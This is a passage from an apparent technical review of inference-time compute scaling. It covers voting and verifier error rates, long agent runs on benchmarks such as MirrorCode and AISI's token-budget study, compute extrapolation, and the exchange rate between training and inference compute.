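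Ma and Zhang also looked for outside evidence to override the vote. They had each model write eight programs to calculate the answer, and replaced the voted answer when at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Adding a second model was less useful. It could improve a weak model's answers, but no combination reliably beat the stronger model working alone.

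*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports from real data that voting can change which of two models is better. Suppose one model always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, while another has a 55% chance of being right on every question. Voting doesn't help the first model, but it raises the second model's accuracy toward 100% as more answers are sampled.

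### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is right, such as a set of tests for a program. With a verifier, a user can have the model keep trying until an answer passes. The more often the verifier accepts wrong answers, the less the user can trust the one that passed.

Suppose right answers always pass, and wrong answers pass with probability f. A given attempt is right and passes with probability p. It is wrong and passes anyway with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

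p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, the probability that the first accepted answer is correct is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or 17%. This probability does not depend on the number of attempts. After 100 attempts, the user is almost certain to have an accepted answer, but the first one accepted is still wrong five times out of six.

| Success rate per attempt | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
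|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

A weaker model needs a better verifier. A sound proof checker has f = 0, so every proof it accepts is correct, even if the model rarely finds one. Verifiers that sometimes reject right answers do less damage than those that accept wrong ones, since the user can usually compensate with more attempts.

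Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this limit on the short programming tasks in HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set of hidden tests to determine whether programs were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For several of these models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts with that verifier could bring those models up to GPT-4o's level.

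They then asked how many attempts a user should make if compute were free but accepting a wrong program did harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison. The reason, again, is that tasks vary in difficulty. Easy tasks produce an accepted program within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where p is low and a larger share of accepted programs is wrong. At that ratio of harm to benefit, an accepted program is worth using only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. In the table, with f = 5%, only the 50% row meets that standard.

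Much of the effect came from tasks with especially poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit. The work also covers only short programs and models that are now old. But the formula applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers, so it matters for interpreting Brown and colleagues' programming results. Their 56% on SWE-bench Lite is the share of issues for which at least one attempt passed the project's tests, and some of those fixes may be wrong. They also found that 11.3% of the issues had tests that sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same code, although excluding those issues hardly changed the result.

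### Checking each step

If a checker judges only finished answers, whatever the model writes after its first mistake is wasted. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. Only 2.8% of attempts succeed, so the model writes about 350 steps on average to complete a correct solution. If a perfect checker judged every step, the model could retry each step until it was right and finish after about 14 steps on average.

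Real step-level verifiers, called process reward models, only estimate whether a partial solution is promising. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters*, trained one without human judgements of individual steps. From each step, the model completed the solution many times, and the verifier learned to predict how often such completions reached the right answer. They compared three ways of using it on MATH:

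- Best-of-n writes n complete solutions and uses the verifier to choose among their answers.
- Beam search writes several candidates for the next step, keeps those with the best scores and continues from them. It repeats this until the solutions are complete.
- Lookahead search also writes a few steps beyond each candidate before scoring it, which gives the verifier more to judge but takes more compute.

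Beam search did best with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew. A search that always keeps the highest-scoring steps also keeps steps that the verifier wrongly scores highly, and a larger search finds more of them.

The best method also depended on how hard the question was for the model. On easier questions, where a first attempt was often close, revising the answer several times worked well. Harder questions benefited more from independent attempts or tree search, which try different approaches. By choosing the method according to difficulty, Snell and colleagues matched best-of-n with about a quarter of the compute. The real saving would be smaller, because they estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts per question and did not count that compute.

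DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models and tree search while developing R1 and abandoned both. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is right. Text also has far more possible continuations than a board game, where tree search works well.

### Parallel attempts as a product

Google used many attempts per problem to set records before it sold the method as a feature. Chen and colleagues describe how its Gemini Ultra model set a record on MMLU by voting over 32 attempts. AlphaCode 2, Google's programming system, wrote up to a million programs per contest problem, filtered them, and performed at the 85th percentile of human contestants.

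Parallel reasoning became commercially available in 2025. Google describes Gemini Deep Think as exploring many ideas at once and revising or combining them before it answers, so the attempts are not fully independent. The version released that August to subscribers paying about $250 a month scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 88.0% for the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had also trained Deep Think to reason in parallel and given it more time to think, so parallel attempts account for only part of the gain.

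GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI said used parallel inference compute, scored 88.4% on GPQA Diamond without tools, against 85.7% for GPT-5 with ordinary reasoning, which means it made about a fifth fewer errors. It cost developers 12 times as much per token, although we can't tell from the price how much compute it used.

Subagents, such as those in GPT-5.6's Ultra setting, divide a task instead of repeating it. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a research system where one Claude model assigned separate searches to others beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate web-browsing test, Anthropic found that token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance, so the advantage may come largely from using more tokens.

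## Long agent runs with tools and feedback

In an agent run, the model reasons about the task and writes a command, for example to edit a file or run a program. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the context, and the model uses that output to correct its plan before writing the next command. Researchers call the basic version of this loop ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

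Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* (2026), a programming benchmark developed with the AI evaluation organisation METR, depends heavily on this feedback. The model has to rebuild an existing program without access to its source code or the internet. It can read the documentation and run the original program on any input, so a run goes roughly like this:

1. The model runs the original program on some input and looks at the output.
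2. It writes or changes code in its own version.
3. It calls a tool that runs its version on a set of visible tests.
4. It looks for the cause of any mismatch, perhaps by running the original again, and returns to step 2.

The new program must match the original's output exactly on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average, so a program that only stores the answers to the visible ones will fail.

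### Past the context window

Every command and its output take up space in the context, so a long run eventually fills it. The usual remedy is context compaction, which replaces earlier steps with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. A summary leaves out details, but the model can still reopen the files it has written to disk.

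Compaction also reduces the number of tokens a run uses. The budgets in these experiments count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and the model rereads its whole context at every call. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. The first step then counts as 2,000 tokens, the second as 4,000 and the 65th as 130,000, for a total of about 4.3 million. If the scaffold replaces the old steps with a 5,000-token summary each time the context fills up, a budget of 10 million tokens lasts for about 160 steps. Without compaction, 160 steps would take about 26 million tokens.

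Only about 320,000 of those 10 million tokens are new text. The rest are earlier context that the model processes again. Providers can store the calculations for text the model has already processed, so a run may use far less than 2N FLOP per token counted. Token budgets for agent runs are therefore not directly comparable with the length of a chain of thought.

### Weeks of programming in one run

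Epoch AI and METR gave models far more than the usual $1 to $10 per programming task. The original experiments allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt for all but the largest programs. In the example above, a run of that length would go through more than 200 summaries. The public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI help. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but they did not count as solved because the benchmark requires every test to pass.

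Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes overall results showing that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. Opus 4.7 also rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. The models struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code.

Very long runs don't guarantee success. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* (2026) reports that no model fully solved any task in the largest of the three size classes. One run on one of the largest programs presumably fell short too, even though it lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Models that failed a task still typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

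The programs are open source, so the models may have seen the original code in pretraining. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did appear to have memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, although it may have helped. If it did, some of the apparent return on inference compute is a return on pretraining.

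MirrorCode shows what models can achieve with very large budgets, but not how much of that achievement depends on the budget size. To measure that, researchers need to test the same models at budgets ranging from small to large.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Three came from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All used the same simple scaffold, with high reasoning effort and up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. The models could submit an answer, continue working and submit again, up to 999 times.

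The team compared two kinds of feedback. In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first correct one. On HealthBench, a medical test, it received a partial score. In the other condition, it was told only that its answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task in each condition, nearly 24,000 runs in all. A separate model ended a run after finding at least three equivalent answers in a row.

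| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
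| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (difficult health questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For benchmarks that people run at a range of budgets, the table takes the top of the range as the usual budget. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the usual and tested budgets. This adjustment matters for TerminalBench, where the gain looks small mainly because the tested budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the token limit. On HealthBench, 600 times as many tokens barely improved scores, and every model levelled off within the usual budget.

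The FrontierMath result is the least certain. The test had only 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so the paper's average gain of 11.7 points equals one to two extra problems. The gain also varied greatly between models (± 11.0 points), and newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

The study adds results that AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests in which models received feedback on success. The first consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model exploits a security weakness to find hidden text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Three of five models were still improving at that limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped making progress, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled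 off after completing most of the steps.

All these figures come from one scaffold, so a flat curve shows only that more compute didn't help with that scaffold. A better one might get more out of the same tokens.

### What feedback adds

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks, but feedback on correctness made a clear difference on only two. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench.

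Feedback of this kind is realistic for programming, where users can often supply tests. It is much less realistic for the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, because someone who already had the answers would not need to ask. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions so that a model could not try every option, but the larger gain on this benchmark is still better evidence about search with a perfect verifier than about ordinary use.

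Even the scores without feedback are generous, because a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. The scores therefore measure coverage, and a user would still have to know which submission to trust. When the team counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

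More tokens often added little, partly because models seem to run out of new ideas on these tasks long before they reach the token limit. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench stopped because the model kept giving the same answer, and only a few reached the limit. On FrontierMath, 90% of the gain from repeated submissions came within the first three.

On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of runs without feedback used the whole budget. Without feedback, models needed up to 14 submissions to get 90% of the gain, but only five with it. Feedback that an answer is wrong may help a model decide when to try a different approach.

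### One long run or ten short ones

The same budget allows one long run or several shorter ones that start from scratch. McFadyen and colleagues used their data to compare a single run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
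| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 million to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 million to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 million to 30 million |

(For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counted as correct if it scored above the median.)

Fresh starts helped most on the two benchmarks without tools, where a model can produce a complete answer quickly. On the other benchmarks, a short run may end before the model has explored the problem or tested a solution. At budgets smaller than the one in the last column, splitting the tokens across several runs therefore lowers the average score.

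The newer models benefited less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten shorter runs than with one long run, even at the full 10 million tokens. This comparison favours the shorter runs, because it assumes there is a way to pick out the successful one.

### Newer models gain more

Older models often could not make up the difference with a larger budget. On FrontierMath, the curves of the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened early, while those of later models generally kept rising. To find out what had improved, McFadyen and colleagues measured three things on the five main benchmarks and the capture-the-flag tasks:

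- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, which rules out a single lucky success.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve those tasks.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks, with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks. They were also more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks but did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

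A newer model might seem inefficient because it solves harder tasks that need more tokens, so the team repeated the efficiency analysis using only the tasks every model could solve. The overall pattern stayed the same. Costs on MirrorCode are just as uneven. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Opus 4.1.

Newer models could solve some tasks that older models could not solve at any token budget in the study. This differs from a gain in efficiency alone, which an older model could match by using more tokens. On these tasks, better training and more inference compute are largely complements, because training determines how much a model can do with a long run. However, the study cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning, because the developers changed both between releases.

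Average scores also don't show where newer models got worse. AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability* (2026), reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

The follow-up also explains why a fixed budget affects some tasks more than others. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and compared the time each would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The relationship was a power law:

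tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. But each point is the recorded success that used the fewest tokens, so wasteful runs alone are unlikely to explain the trend.

AISI also roughly estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. These figures rise much faster than the fitted power law. With an exponent of 1.0, if a one-minute task took 10,000 tokens, a task lasting a 40-hour week would be 2,400 times as long and take only 24 million. The power law probably better describes the successful runs that use the fewest tokens, while the rough estimates may describe more typical successful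 runs.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. About 8% of the capture-the-flag tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The budget therefore affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours on its capture-the-flag tasks.

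Here, 20 times as many tokens gave a horizon seven times as long. If tokens were the only limit, the power law would imply a horizon at least 20 times as long. The smaller increase suggests that models fail many of the longer tasks for other reasons, such as a missing skill or an undetected early mistake.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI had earlier estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For illustration, making a 4.7-month doubling trend 60% steeper would shorten the doubling time to about 2.9 months. Tests with small budgets underestimate newer models more because those models make better use of extra tokens. AISI had already warned in March 2026 that modest limits understate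 what models can do on cyber tasks.

### Beyond the compute used in training

A model might benefit from long runs only if its training included runs of similar length, or it might keep improving at lengths beyond those in its training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes these cases and calls the second compute extrapolation. Suppose a model's reinforcement learning never used more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task. In the first case, a budget of a million tokens is no better than one of 100,000, while in the second the model continues to improve with the larger budget.

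Extrapolation considerably affects whether inference compute can substitute for pretraining. If a model can extrapolate to runs longer than those it was trained on, users can reach levels of performance that never occurred in training by paying for more inference; otherwise, the developer has to train on longer tasks first. This applies to ways of using compute that a model learns, such as writing longer chains of thought or dividing work among agents. Majority voting has no such training limit because it is done outside the model.

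Tillman sets the dividing line at a level N, chosen so that tasks using no more than N FLOP apiece together account for 99% of the training compute. The longest single task in training would be a poor dividing line because a model learns little from one exceptional case. Two measures describe what happens above N.

The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. If a model improves up to 20 times N and no further, its ceiling is 20. Tillman thinks that in many cases the ceiling may be extremely high or may not exist.

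The slope, p, shows how well the earlier trend continues. If f(C) is the performance predicted for compute C by a curve fitted to results below N, then p is the number that makes this formula match the actual result:

performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose a model scores 60% at N, and the fitted curve predicts 75% at 10 times N. If the model scores 67.5%, it has made half the predicted gain, so p = 0.5. A slope of 1 means the old trend continues, and a slope of 0 means the extra compute adds nothing. Tillman expects the slope to fall as compute rises far above N.

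Tillman thinks o1 and R1 were limited to the amount of compute per task that they had used in training, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation beyond that only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used per training task. DeepSeek did publish a limit for R1-Zero, which trained on attempts of at most 65,536 tokens.

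The FrontierMath curves fit Tillman's dates. The two models that levelled off early came out in May and August 2025, and the four that generally kept improving came out from November 2025 onwards. This is weak support because it rests on 12 problems and nobody outside the companies knows N for any of these models. The later models could instead have kept improving because they were trained on longer tasks.

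MirrorCode's longest runs are harder to explain that way. DeepSeek's method used 16 attempts per training question, which would cost $41,600 at $2,600 per run. Developers pay less than the public price for their own models, but they are still unlikely to have used much of their training compute on 19-day runs. The gotree run is less certain, because 16 attempts at $251 each would cost only about $4,000.

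Compaction may partly explain how models manage such lengths. Between summaries, the context is no longer than those the model may have been trained on, so a very long run can consist of many stretches of that length. Tillman expects better context management and the use of several agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope.

Tillman also expects higher ceilings in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise incremental progress. AISI likewise found that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model can't check its answer to a health question this way.

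## The exchange rate between training and inference compute

If inference compute can replace training compute, different combinations of the two can reach the same test score. A heavily trained model might reach it with a short answer, and a lightly trained one with a long run. On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, these combinations form an equal-capability curve.

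The slope of the curve is the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. Both axes are logarithmic, so the rate compares orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

exchange rate = orders of magnitude of inference compute added / orders of magnitude of training compute saved

At an exchange rate of 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times the inference compute per task to perform equally well. At a rate of 2, it needs a hundred times as much, so substitution is more attractive when the rate is low. If the rate is a constant ε, the inference compute needed per task is proportional to T^(−ε), where T is training compute.

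The exchange rate can't be constant. A model with too little training never reaches a given score, however long it runs, so the curve becomes vertical on the left. It flattens on the right because even the best-trained model has to read the question and write an answer. The curve looks roughly like an L, and Epoch AI says the useful range between the two arms often covers a few orders of magnitude.

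Each curve also applies to only one score on one set of tasks, and the exchange rate depends on whether the vertical axis is in tokens or FLOP.

### Hex

Jones (2021) made the cleanest measurement in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, by training about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero, a training method in which a network learns by playing against itself and looks ahead with a tree search before each move. Jones varied training compute by changing the size of the network and the length of the training run, and inference compute by changing the size of the search, from 1 node to 512. Matches between the resulting players gave each an Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess.

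On a 9 × 9 board, the combinations of training and inference compute that produced the same rating formed straight lines on logarithmic axes. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute needed for a given rating by a factor of about 15. One order of magnitude of training compute therefore replaced about 1.18 (log₁₀ 15) orders of magnitude of inference compute. This held until the search had shrunk to a single node, the minimum.

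Jones had thought of inference compute as much cheaper than training compute and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

Hex suits this kind of trade unusually well. A program can simulate the rules perfectly, every game has a clear winner, and the networks learned with the same kind of search they used in play. The largest training runs used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundred million times less than a language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

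### Five techniques compared

Villalobos and Atkinson extended the question to language models in 2023 and collected evidence on several techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of how far each technique can trade one kind of compute for the other, in orders of magnitude. The last column here divides the inference figure by the training figure.

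| Technique | Span in training compute | Span in inference compute | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning (removing parameters from a model) | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Repeated attempts with expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| Repeated attempts with cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |

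Their rule of thumb was that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference and adds somewhat more than one to the other. Forethought summarises this work and Jones's as finding that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more pretraining compute, a rate of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of pretraining.

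Repeated attempts, when checking them takes little compute, have the worst exchange rate in the table but can replace training compute over by far the widest range. Someone with a proof checker can use a thousand times less training compute, but only by using a million times more inference compute. That might be sensible for proving one important theorem, though it would make no sense for a chatbot.

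The survey gave no figure for chain of thought, whose length couldn't be adjusted at the time. Reasoning models have since made chain of thought one of the main ways to use inference compute, so the 2023 estimates provide little direct evidence about today's systems.

### Against a model 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues compared two ways to use a fixed compute budget. Suppose a developer has 14 times the compute needed to train a small model and serve all its later use. The developer can build a model with 14 times the parameters, or keep the small model and run it longer on every question.

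How much longer depends on how many questions there are. Let R be the number of tokens the model will write over its lifetime in ordinary single answers, divided by the number of tokens in its pretraining. The team used the standard 6N FLOP per token for training but allowed 4N for inference, double the usual figure, to cover a verifier. Making the model M times larger multiplies both costs by M. With the same total budget, the small model can therefore multiply its inference compute per question by

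M + 1.5 × (M − 1) / R

For M = 14, the three values of R in the experiment give:

| R | Small model's compute per question, relative to one ordinary answer of its own | Relative to one answer from the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 258 times | 18 times |
| 0.40 | 63 times | 4.5 times |
| 11 | 16 times | 1.1 times |

The comparison used MATH and a version of Google's PaLM 2, and the larger model answered each question once. When the small model spent its extra compute on revising its answers, it was more accurate than the larger model at every difficulty level at R = 0.08, with a relative gain of 21.6% on easy questions. At R = 11 it was still more accurate on easy questions, but its accuracy on hard ones was 37.2% lower in relative terms. Searching with a step-level verifier worked less well, ranging from 19.1% better than the larger model on easy questions at the lowest R to 52.9%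 worse on hard ones at the highest.

These results imply very different exchange rates for easy and hard questions. At R = 11, the small model beat the larger one on easy questions with 1.1 times as much inference compute per question. It made up for a 14-fold difference in training with almost no extra inference compute, an exchange rate below 0.05. This worked because the larger model uses 14 times as much compute per token, so the small model can make 14 attempts with the compute the larger model needs for one. On the hardest questions, extra inference brought few benefits, and there may be no practical exchange rate. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not exchangeable one for one.

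The design probably favours the small model somewhat. The larger model had more parameters but no more training data, whereas the Chinchilla rule would have divided the extra compute between parameters and data. The larger model was also tested without revision or search, either of which might have extended its lead on hard questions.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) found that search could close even larger gaps in model size. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, a 1-billion-parameter model using search beat a 405-billion-parameter model answering without it. A 3-billion-parameter model using search also beat the 405-billion-parameter model, both on MATH-500 and on the harder AIME.

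This doesn't mean that search can generally replace a factor of several hundred in model size. MATH-500 is easy for good models. On 76.2% of its problems, a 72-billion-parameter model was right in more than 80% of its attempts, which leaves little room for a larger model to show an advantage. The verifiers had up to 72 billion parameters, so the model writing the answers could be the smaller part of the system. The choice of verifier also mattered a great deal. With some verifiers, an 8-billion-parameter model did worse using search than using a plain majority vote, because those verifiers had been trained on other models' outputs and misjudged its steps.

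FLOP-matched comparisons also leave out two disadvantages of inference compute. In *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, Snell (2026), who led the earlier PaLM 2 experiment, points out that extra inference makes users wait and that the model repeats work on related questions because it treats every prompt separately. One proposed remedy is "sleep-time compute", in which the model studies a document before anyone asks about it. When many questions concern the same document, the compute used to prepare is spread across them, which improves the effective exchange rate.

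### An estimate from reasoning models

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) made a newer estimate from public benchmark results for recent models. The paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, examined whether limits on training compute would still restrain capability. It grouped models by estimated training compute and averaged the ten best scores in each group at different levels of token use. It then used these averages to find how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

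Models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The post mistakenly describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The actual factor is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

The corrected figure is almost the same as Jones's 1.18, but the two measure different things. Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens, and a token takes less compute on a smaller model. Under the compute-optimal rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about 3.2 times fewer parameters, so 14.4 times as many tokens take about 4.6 times as much compute, which is a rate of 0.66. This conversion is rough because real models often depart from the rule, but it suggests that counting tokens overstates how much inference compute is needed to replace training compute.

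The bands add more uncertainty. Each covers half an order of magnitude, so two models from bands that start a factor of ten apart could differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The same token counts would then give rates between 0.8 and 2.3. The training figures for most closed models are themselves estimates.

The bands also mix models from different companies and years. A recent model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP may have had better data and more reinforcement learning than an older one trained with 10²⁵. If so, better training methods account for part of what looks like inference compute replacing training compute.

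Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two open-weight OpenAI models avoids the last problem because both were released on the same day. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, was trained with about nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. These estimates of the gains use only two effort settings per model, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

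The larger model tended to gain more per token on the harder benchmarks. Where that happens, raising both models' token budgets widens the gap between them, as McFadyen and colleagues found in long agent runs. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores also stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget.

### The break-even number of queries

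The earlier example, in which extra training paid off after about 8 billion answers, assumed a rate of 1 in tokens. At any rate, the two routes use the same total compute when

number of queries = training compute saved / extra inference compute per query

The example below uses the corrected GPQA ratio of 14.4. It compares two hypothetical models and assumes they perform equally well only for the sake of the arithmetic.

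| | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 316 billion |
| Tokens per query | 144,000 | 10,000 |
| Inference compute per query | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |

The first model uses 9 × 10²⁵ fewer FLOP in training but 2.25 × 10¹⁶ more FLOP on each query, so the break-even point is about 4 billion queries.

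A service that handles a billion questions a day would use more extra inference compute than it saved in training after four days, half the time in the earlier example. A research group with 10,000 hard problems would spend an extra 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP on inference, about 1/400,000 of the training compute it saved. Substituting inference compute for training compute therefore still suits a small number of hard tasks, but not mass use.

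The result is sensitive to the exchange rate. If the larger model still uses 10,000 tokens, the break-even point moves as follows:

| Tokens needed by the smaller model | Exchange rate in tokens | Break-even queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 6.6 billion |
| 144,000 | 1.16 | 4.0 billion |
| 250,000 | 1.4 | 2.1 billion |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 0.5 billion |

If the smaller model needs less than 3.16 times as many tokens as the larger one, it uses less compute on every query as well as in training, so its total compute stays lower no matter how many queries are run. Snell and colleagues' small model came close to meeting this condition on easy questions.

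The 2N rule also leaves out the compute used to compare each token with earlier ones, which matters for an answer of 144,000 tokens. For a model shaped like Chinchilla, including it would cut the break-even point roughly in half.

Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026), in *FLOP-Efficient Training*, derived a similar bound for a developer who stops a training run early and makes up the difference with repeated attempts. If the shortened run uses a fraction r of the original training compute, and inference costs λ times as much as before, the saving lasts until

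inference tokens = 6 × (1 − r) / (λ − 1) × training tokens

With 3 trillion training tokens, r = 0.4 and λ = 8, this gives 1.54 trillion tokens, or 1.5 billion answers of 1,024 tokens each. The factor of 6 assumes that a token takes six times as much compute in training as in inference. The usual approximations of 6N FLOPs per training token and 2N per inference token give a ratio of 3, which would halve the bound to about 750 million answers.

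Amer and colleagues stopped training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, after about 8% of the full run. With eight attempts per problem, the partly trained model matched the fully trained model's single-attempt score on the programming test HumanEval. A problem counted as solved if any of the eight attempts was correct, so only someone who can test the programs gets the saving in training compute.

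### Choosing a point on the curve

A developer who expects a certain amount of use can choose any point on an equal-capability curve. For Q queries that each take I FLOP of inference, total compute is T + Q × I. With a constant exchange rate ε, cutting training by 1% raises inference by about ε%. The total stops falling when the 1% saved in training equals the ε% added in inference, so it is lowest when

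T = ε × Q × I

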